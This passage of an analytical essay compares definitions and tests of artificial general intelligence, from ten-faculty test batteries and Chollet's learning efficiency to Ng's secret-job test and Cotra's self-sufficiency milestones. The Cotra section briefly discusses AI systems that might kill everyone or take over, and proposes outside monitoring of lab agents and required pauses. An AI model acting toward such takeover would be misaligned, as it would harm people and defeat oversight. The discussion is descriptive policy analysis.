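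The grid's main weakness is that nobody can use it to decide whether a particular system has reached a level. A system reaches a level if it performs well enough on "most" cognitive tasks, which raises the same problem as "most" in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or propose a benchmark. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100 percent, since people don't perform consistently at everything either. Yet they also say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at a given level. Read strictly, this means a handful of failures could disqualify a system that performs well enough on the required share of tasks.

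They also warned early on that many tests borrowed from psychology may lack construct validity for computers, and said researchers should check this before using them on AI.

### Ten percentiles instead of one score

Google DeepMind did turn to psychology three years later, with more safeguards. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose this procedure:

1. Give the system many private tasks in each of ten mental faculties, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check them.
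2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of the people the system beats, and publish all ten percentages.

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, cover too little of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list of abilities differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both teams worked from research on human minds. Burnell and colleagues list attention, social understanding and metacognition as separate abilities, and they measure speed on its own instead of counting it among the ten. The teams also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues test the complete system, including any tools its developer built in, and admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent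 because she owns a calculator.

Because they don't combine the ten results, they avoid having to choose between system A and system B. They do describe some patterns that matter, such as a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties. This may sound like an average person, but it is considerably harder. If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median in all ten would be

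$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. Human abilities do tend to go together, which raises the share. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would manage it. A definition that required this would exclude most of the people it was based on.

The comparison group also changed, from adults with the relevant skill in 2023 to adults who had finished secondary school in 2026. A system might do better at calculus than 60 percent of that wider group and still be useless to an engineer.

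The biggest gap is that many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social understanding, and most existing benchmarks are public, so developers can train on them. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), launched a contest to build the evaluations.

### How efficiently a system learns

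A battery of tests mostly measures what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can give a system skill at any particular task by building in the knowledge by hand, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by training it on enormous amounts of data. The skill then reflects the effort that went into it and may reveal little about how the system would cope with anything new.

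Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The program that needed 50 games is more intelligent by this measure. To score a system, an examiner would measure how much skill it gained on each of a range of tasks, and how different the test situations were from what it had practised. The examiner would then lower the score according to how much prior knowledge and practice the system had needed. A right answer to the strawberry question therefore earns a model little credit if the model's training data included it.

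What goes into that adjustment is hard to measure. Nobody can say how much of a language model's training bears on a particular puzzle, and people bring decades of experience and whatever evolution has given them. Chollet's puzzles avoid this problem by using tasks that should be new to everyone, but the ARC Prize Foundation now suspects that models have practised on similar ones. Counting a player's actions in ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency within the game but leaves out earlier training.

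The definition also has the odd consequence that a system that had slowly learned every job in the economy would count as less intelligent than a quick learner that couldn't yet do any of them. That makes sense for a scientist who studies learning, but an employer would surely prefer the system that can already do the work.

Chollet limited his measure to the kinds of task that people face, because he didn't think any intelligence could be general across all possible tasks. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had tried to cover all of them. Their universal measure, from 2007, scores an agent $\pi$ by

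$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{e\in E}2^{-K(e)}\,V_e(\pi)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, from noughts and crosses to a busy office. $V_e(\pi)$ is the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in environment $e$. $K(e)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The score adds up the agent's expected rewards in all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

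The definition isn't modeled on humans, and an octopus or a thermostat could in principle get a score. But nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. That program's length also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any given program, choosing the right language can put its score close to the maximum.

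The weights would be a problem even if the calculation were possible. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of less than a billionth. A call centre would need a far longer description, so an agent's inability to work in one would make a negligible difference to its score.

### A job that nobody reveals in advance

The computer scientist Andrew Ng would put the call centre at the heart of the test. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes the Turing-AGI test:

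1. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work and keeps it secret beforehand. It might start with training as a call centre operator.
3. The subject does the work, taking calls for example, and gets feedback along the way.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

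Ng thinks this matches what the public means by AGI, and that companies say AGI is near only by setting a much lower bar. He thinks Turing's original game is too easy to win by tricks. In the Loebner Prize contests, programs fooled the judges partly by imitating human typing errors. He also objects to fixed benchmarks because developers adjust their models to them, if only indirectly. If every AI failed his test, he would welcome the result as a check on hype.

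Keeping the job secret is a good defence against training to the test, and several days of work with feedback would reveal weaknesses that a short question can't, such as forgetting yesterday's instructions. But secrecy has limits. In a forum thread about *The Batch*, the newsletter that carried Ng's proposal, one reader doubts that any task a person designs can be new enough to avoid familiar patterns. Companies have been building AI for call centre work for years, for example.

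A more serious weakness is that one job is still one task. Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do, or how different they have to be. Suppose that judges pick jobs at random from all the work that people do remotely. A system that can do a share $q$ of those jobs passes $n$ trials in a row with probability

$$q^n$$

A system that can do only half of the jobs has an even chance of passing a single trial, so a company could announce AGI after one lucky pass. That system would pass five trials in a row only about 3 percent of the time, while one that can do 95 percent of the jobs would pass all five about 77 percent of the time. Repeated trials would therefore separate the two fairly well, but each takes days, needs a skilled human for comparison, and requires a judge who hasn't used the same idea before. Judges also pick jobs they know how to design and grade rather than picking at random,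 which probably excludes much of the loosely defined work that current models do worst.

### Whether generality is always relative

The results of all these tests depend on which tasks somebody chose and how much each one counts. Majumdar tries to prove that this is true of every definition. In Majumdar's framework, a system must meet nine requirements, such as learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and judging its own chances of success. The argument relies mostly on the requirement of breadth, which is to reach a stated level of performance on all but a small share $\delta$ of tasks.

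Whether a system counts as general depends partly on the world in which it is judged. A system that is good at translation and bad at bookkeeping would pass in a world where translation is the only task and fail in one where bookkeeping is the only task, even though the system itself is the same in both.

GPT-5's scores show the same effect in a less extreme form. GPT-5 gets 57 percent when all ten abilities have equal weight. It would get 97 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, and 0 percent if only storing memories did.

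The proof assumes only that the system does better at some tasks than at others, that the pass mark falls between its better and worse results, and that the system meets the other requirements in the world where it passes. These assumptions are weak enough that the proof applies equally to people. A good translator who can't keep accounts is no more general in Majumdar's sense than the machine. Majumdar accepts this, describing human competence as an adaptation to a fairly narrow range of tasks.

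Majumdar's claim that a small change in the distribution of tasks can reverse the verdict needs more care. Suppose that a system fails at a share $f$ of its current tasks. Then the work changes, so that a share $\eta$ of it now consists of a task that the system can't do, while everything else shrinks in proportion. The new share of failures is

$$f(1-\eta)+\eta$$

The system stops qualifying when this exceeds $\delta$, which happens when

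$$\eta>\frac{\delta-f}{1-f}$$

If the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks, the size of the change that reverses the verdict depends on how close the system already is to the limit:

| Tasks the system fails now | Change that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 5% of the work |
| 2% | Just over 3% |
| 4.9% | About 0.1% |

Majumdar's proof requires the system to fail at least one task, which is a safe assumption, and it covers only changes larger than $\delta$. Majumdar nevertheless concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can reverse the verdict. That is true of a system right at the limit but not of one well within it. The same is true of any pass mark. A student who barely passes an exam might have failed with one different question, but people don't conclude from this that exam results are meaningless.

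No person or machine would pass a test that tried to avoid the problem by requiring a system to do well under every possible distribution. Majumdar shows that the system's guaranteed score would be its score on its worst task, because some distribution consists entirely of that task. The test would therefore apply the lowest-score rule to every task.

This argument should not be a problem for a definition that states its tasks openly. Hendrycks and colleagues name ten abilities and weight them equally, so GPT-5's score of 57 percent stays the same however the rest of the world changes. This is roughly what Majumdar asks for, though they would need stricter rules on tools and grading to satisfy the framework fully. The argument does count against treating a score from one battery of tests as a measure of general intelligence.

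Majumdar also argues that no computer program could tell from a system's code, in every case, whether the system is an AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result about programs that may run forever. The argument matters little for a definition with a finite list of tasks and a time limit, because an examiner can run the system on all of them.

Listing the tasks in a definition doesn't show that they are the right ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The best choice depends on why someone wants to know whether a system counts as AGI, so a set of tests that suits a psychologist may not suit an employer.

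AI itself can also change the right mix of tasks. Suppose a definition counts only work that people are still paid to do, and a system can do 95 percent of it. Once companies hand most of that work over to the system, it will be unable to do a larger share of the work left to people. The system could then fall below the definition's threshold without having become any worse.

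## Whether AGI needs a threshold at all

Some definitions of AGI set a pass mark, such as 100 percent on ten abilities or a 5 percent failure rate on tasks. Many useful words have no such threshold, and some people think "AGI" doesn't need one either.

### Words with blurred edges

Someone with no hair is bald, and someone with 100,000 hairs isn't, but nobody can say at which number baldness begins. Losing a single hair never seems to make the difference. But applying that rule 100,000 times implies that a person with no hair isn't bald either. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about where this reasoning goes wrong, while people have gone on using words like "bald".

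A word is *vague* if it has clear cases, clear non-cases, and borderline cases that no further facts would settle. "Bald" is vague because you could count every hair on some people's heads and still not know whether to call them bald.

"AGI" is harder to apply than "bald" because it involves more than one quantity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability battery and Chollet's learning efficiency each measure a different quantity.

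A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, compares "human intelligence" to "game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word that people use easily but can't define. The commenter imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people would call this a game because it's a form of play, while others would disagree because it involves no choices. The word worked well for human pastimes, but its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to this one. The commenter thinks AI is a similar case and needs new categories.

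### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think the old category works well enough. Their commentary in Nature starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". But they argue that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

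They also argue that people never settle the question with a single test when they judge each other. People talk to someone, watch how they solve problems, and let the evidence accumulate. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the authors' university, describes the three tiers of evidence they apply to machines.

| Tier | Evidence | Leading models in February 2026, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
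| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans get there |

Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, nine months later, is at least a candidate for the top tier.

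Chen and colleagues answer most objections by asking whether the same standard would rule out a person or an intelligent alien. The replies in the table come from readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

| Objection to current models | Chen and colleagues' answer | A reader's reply |
|---|---|---|
| They state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases too | A professor can tell you roughly where her answers might be weak |
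| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | So large a gap suggests that children learn in a different way |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi only answered when someone asked | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| They have no body | The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech | The authors define AGI by human tasks, and some of those involve controlling a body |

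The answer about bodies is inconsistent, but counting only tasks that need no movement, as most of the field now does, could fix it. The answer about falsehoods is weaker because it doesn't address Marcus's complaint that models often can't detect when they are likely to be wrong.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging by behaviour at all. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. But if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake apples, you would need to look harder, and doing so wouldn't be prejudice. You already know that a human brain produced another person's good answer, but not a language model's. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, a theory of mind that makes behaviour decisive.

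Maudlin is right that background knowledge changes what a good answer proves. But he also holds that no performance, however good, could be sufficient proof, because a giant look-up table like Block's could produce it. His argument, like Block's, still allows behaviour to be strong evidence, and researchers can also study how a model reaches its answers.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that statistical token prediction is enough to explain what language models do, so there is no need to add intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of nerve cells, it wouldn't follow that people had never been intelligent. We can also know that a model predicts tokens without knowing how it does so, and one of the Nature authors, Leon Bergen, says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

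A more damaging reply concerns the tiers. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they later revised to answer the Nature commentary, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that a series of tests is only as valid as the tests in it. A high score can reflect either ability or training data that covered the material, and no one outside the company can tell the two apart.

Passes, like failures, add up only if the tests are unrelated. Suppose that exposure alone gives a system without general intelligence a 30 percent chance of passing any one of five tests. If the five chances are independent, it passes them all with probability

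$$0.3^5\approx 0.002$$

or about once in 400 attempts. If all five tests draw on the same internet text, so that a system exposed to one has been exposed to them all, it passes all five 30 percent of the time. Adding more tests of the same sort then adds almost nothing.

Memorisation is a good reason to discount exam results, but it doesn't explain well how a model could find a new proof, since no training data contained it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's example is also out of date. They cite ARC-AGI-2 as a benchmark that resists memorisation and on which models scored in the low single digits, but the newest models have almost solved it.

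Chen and colleagues' argument would have a gap even if the tests were perfect. A vague word applies firmly only in clear cases, and a system that can prove a famous theorem but struggles to pick out the main finding of a report is neither a clear yes, like a person, nor a clear no, like a calculator. It may be a borderline case. Their argument shows that someone can reasonably call current systems AGI, but not that it would be a mistake to decline to.

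### Dropping the term

Others conclude that the term AGI isn't worth keeping. Milan Griffes posted an exchange with Andrew Conner on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the economist Tyler Cowen said OpenAI's o3 was AGI. Griffes complains that people routinely say the term is badly specified and then predict when AGI will arrive.

Conner compares AGI to an "artificial general machine", as someone in the nineteenth century might have imagined it. Machines turned out to be far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. A dishwasher does about as well as a person but saves time, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner therefore thinks it would be meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at mechanical tasks.

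History supports Conner's point. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads, and Parliament didn't first have to decide whether machines in general had surpassed muscle power. But the comparison is imperfect, because a user can ask one language model for a contract, a poem and a computer program, while an excavator can't sew a shirt. The word "general" was supposed to describe this breadth within a single system, and mechanical engineering never produced much of it.

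Conner doesn't quite abandon the idea either, since he keeps a vague version of it without the name. He thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and to plan for that, though people may not notice the day it becomes true.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and that we don't notice our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is often considered the greatest chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

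Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

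They want a definition of the field's goal to meet three demands:

- It must be feasible, so that someone could in principle reach the goal.
- It must be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general.
- It must be assessable, so that researchers can measure progress.

They reject Legg and Hutter's universal measure as infeasible. They consider the definition in *A Definition of AGI* inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general, and they argue that OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

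The argument from feasibility relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. A method that expects tomorrow to resemble today does well in our world and badly in a world where every pattern reverses. The average gives both worlds equal weight, but real tasks come only from ours. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a fixed amount of energy $E$ divided among $n$ tasks leaves $E/n$ for each, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. This assumes that practice at one task doesn't help with the others, but learning to read helps with almost every office job.

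The argument from consistency depends on taking "general" to mean "covering everything", but people don't use the word that strictly. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner doesn't do heart surgery.

One proposed replacement for AGI is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also do tasks that we can't. Progress would be measured by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. One advantage is that a system could fail at a task today and still meet the definition, as long as it could learn the task. A chatbot that miscounted letters but picked up the skill after two corrections would do well. But "important" is no more exact than "economically valuable", and someone still has to choose which tasks to time.

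Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would throw out the other half of the phrase. They consider "intelligence" too unstable to measure and want to keep "generality", which they define as average performance over a range of tasks. They add that an average isn't enough, because one system might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails trivial ones. So they also measure how widely a system's successes are scattered over levels of difficulty $h$:

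$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{S},\qquad S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $\psi(h)$ is the success rate at difficulty $h$, and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the system succeeds. A system that can do every task up to some difficulty and none above it gets a higher $\Gamma$ than an equally capable one that proves theorems but miscounts letters. But $\Gamma$ is about 3.5 for a system that can do everything up to difficulty 1 and about 0.11 for one that can do everything up to difficulty 10, so the measure makes sense only for comparing systems of similar overall ability.

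### Several milestones instead of one

Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, tries to avoid the term "AGI" but still proposes a threshold, which she hopes will cause less argument. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she calls AI self-sufficient if the existing systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots to do all this.

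She chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she writes that AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and she expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast crazy. She thinks a milestone should expose this kind of disagreement, which phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" hide.

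A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three stages for any industry by imagining what would happen if the people or the machines disappeared. Let $R$ be the normal rate of output or progress, $R_A$ the rate with AI and machines alone, and $R_H$ the rate with people alone.

| Stage | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can make some progress unaided | $R_A>0$ |
| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | $R_A>R_H$ |
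| Supremacy | Progress would speed up without the people | $R_A>R$ |

Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by more than 90 percent without tractors and other machines, but they would fall to zero without people. People can still be very useful after parity. If an AI laboratory's progress dropped from 100 to 40 without its staff and to 20 without its AI, it would have passed parity, though losing the staff would still cut its progress by more than half. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow the program down.

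Cotra applies the stages to both AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, making six milestones that can be years apart. For the end of 2026, a forum summary of her predictions in Planned Obsolescence lists a 10 percent chance of nearly full automation of AI research, a 5 percent chance of AI that outperforms top human experts, and a 2.5 percent chance of self-sufficient AI. If someone had asked her only for "the chance of AGI", she could have given any of those numbers.

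Milestones like these are useful to a government or company only if people can tell when one has been reached and act differently as a result. Cotra focuses on forecasting, so the triggers and checks in the table are only suggestions.

| Milestone | What it could trigger | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Outside monitoring of AI agents inside laboratories | Let agents run a research programme alone for several months |
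| AI research parity | A required pause before a new model helps build its successor | Compare matched teams, one without people and one without AI |
| Self-sufficiency | Nothing new, because precautions would have to be in place already | Look for any job in the supply chain that only people can do |

None of the checks is easy. Cotra expects the first adequate systems to go unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. A short trial would also mislead, because agents can keep following their human colleagues' plans for a while. When she wrote the post, she guessed that research run by agents alone would stall within weeks, but she wasn't sure.

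Nobody can test whether AIs are self-sufficient by removing the humans. An auditor would have to go through the supply chain, and a single irreplaceable technician would mean the AIs aren't self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when robots do most of the work and it isn't clear whether the few remaining people are essential. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she suggests that weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy. These include how many people a population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need expertise or could just follow the AIs' instructions.

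So her milestones also lack sharp boundaries. She calls her own cut-off for full automation, a slowdown of less than 25 percent if the technical staff were removed, "pretty arbitrary". They are still an improvement, because people who disagree about a borderline case would at least know what they were disagreeing about, and a chatbot's spelling would matter only if it disrupted the supply of chips.

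### Why some rules need a sharp line

"Adult" is as vague as "bald", yet many countries let people vote from the day they turn eighteen. People don't mature overnight, but officials need a definite rule for who gets a ballot paper, and a birthday is easy to prove. An arbitrary line is acceptable if it falls among the borderline cases and people can check who has crossed it.

Contracts and safety commitments also need a threshold. A company either has a duty to stop training a model or it doesn't, even if the model's generality is a matter of degree. A vague trigger favours whichever party gains from delay, since that party can always say the case is still borderline. Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with this by replacing AGI in their payment terms with a date and a sum of money.

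Where the line should fall depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a system is dangerous enough to need a precaution, $M$ the cost of missing a dangerous system, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. The precaution is worth taking when $pM>(1-p)F$, which is the same as

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the precaution should start when the probability that a system is AGI reaches 10 percent. A contract that treats both sides' losses equally would take effect only at 50 percent. One definition of AGI with one standard of proof therefore can't suit both.

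A threshold doesn't have to be called AGI. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework set thresholds for particular capabilities, which the companies can apply without deciding whether a model is generally intelligent. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, both companies still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, although Anthropic says it aims to get independent outside review.

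### Marking the strawberry tests

J. E. Aguilera Briones, who wrote that paper, also offers a way to judge whether a definition could settle a dispute. Each definition gets a mark of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- *Operationalizability*: competent people can run the test and get the same result.
- *Generality*: the definition requires breadth, and nobody can narrow the range of tasks after seeing how a system does.
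- *Autonomy*: it states whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to instructions.
- *Reference standard*: it specifies exactly what a system has to match or beat.
- *Stability*: changes leave a record and don't apply to results that are already known.

A separate audit, which gives no marks, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

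No existing definition in the paper gets high marks throughout. The ten-ability definition and Chollet's each earn three highs and two partials, and the one in OpenAI's charter gets five partials. These are one person's judgements, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same marks. Applying the published rules to the strawberry tests gives roughly this:

| Criterion | Letter counting | Duplication |
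|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Partial: the number of tries and the use of tools are open | Partial: nobody has specified how to compare the cells |
| Generality | Low: one tiny skill | Low: one task, however much science it needs |
| Autonomy | Partial: a person asks, but the rules on help are unstated | Partial: a person gives the order, but engineers might do much of the thinking |
| Reference standard | High: the answer is three | Partial: "identical" cells could match more or less closely |
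| Stability | Low: users switch to "cranberry" after a pass | Partial: the core task has lasted, but versions differ on whether the AI must then stop |

Careful drafting could raise most of these marks. For letter counting, the rules might require 99 percent accuracy on 1,000 unpublished words, with no code and a fixed limit on written reasoning. Two laboratories could then run the test and agree on the result. The mark for generality would still be low, so the test would settle disputes about spelling without resolving the argument about AGI.

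The two strawberry tests also differ in who has an interest in the result. Yudkowsky has no obvious financial stake in whether anyone duplicates a strawberry, and no one has the job of certifying it. Letter counting has no official author or examiner, so when OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT could count the r's, the company was judging its own product. Users could challenge the claim only informally, by trying the name of another fruit.
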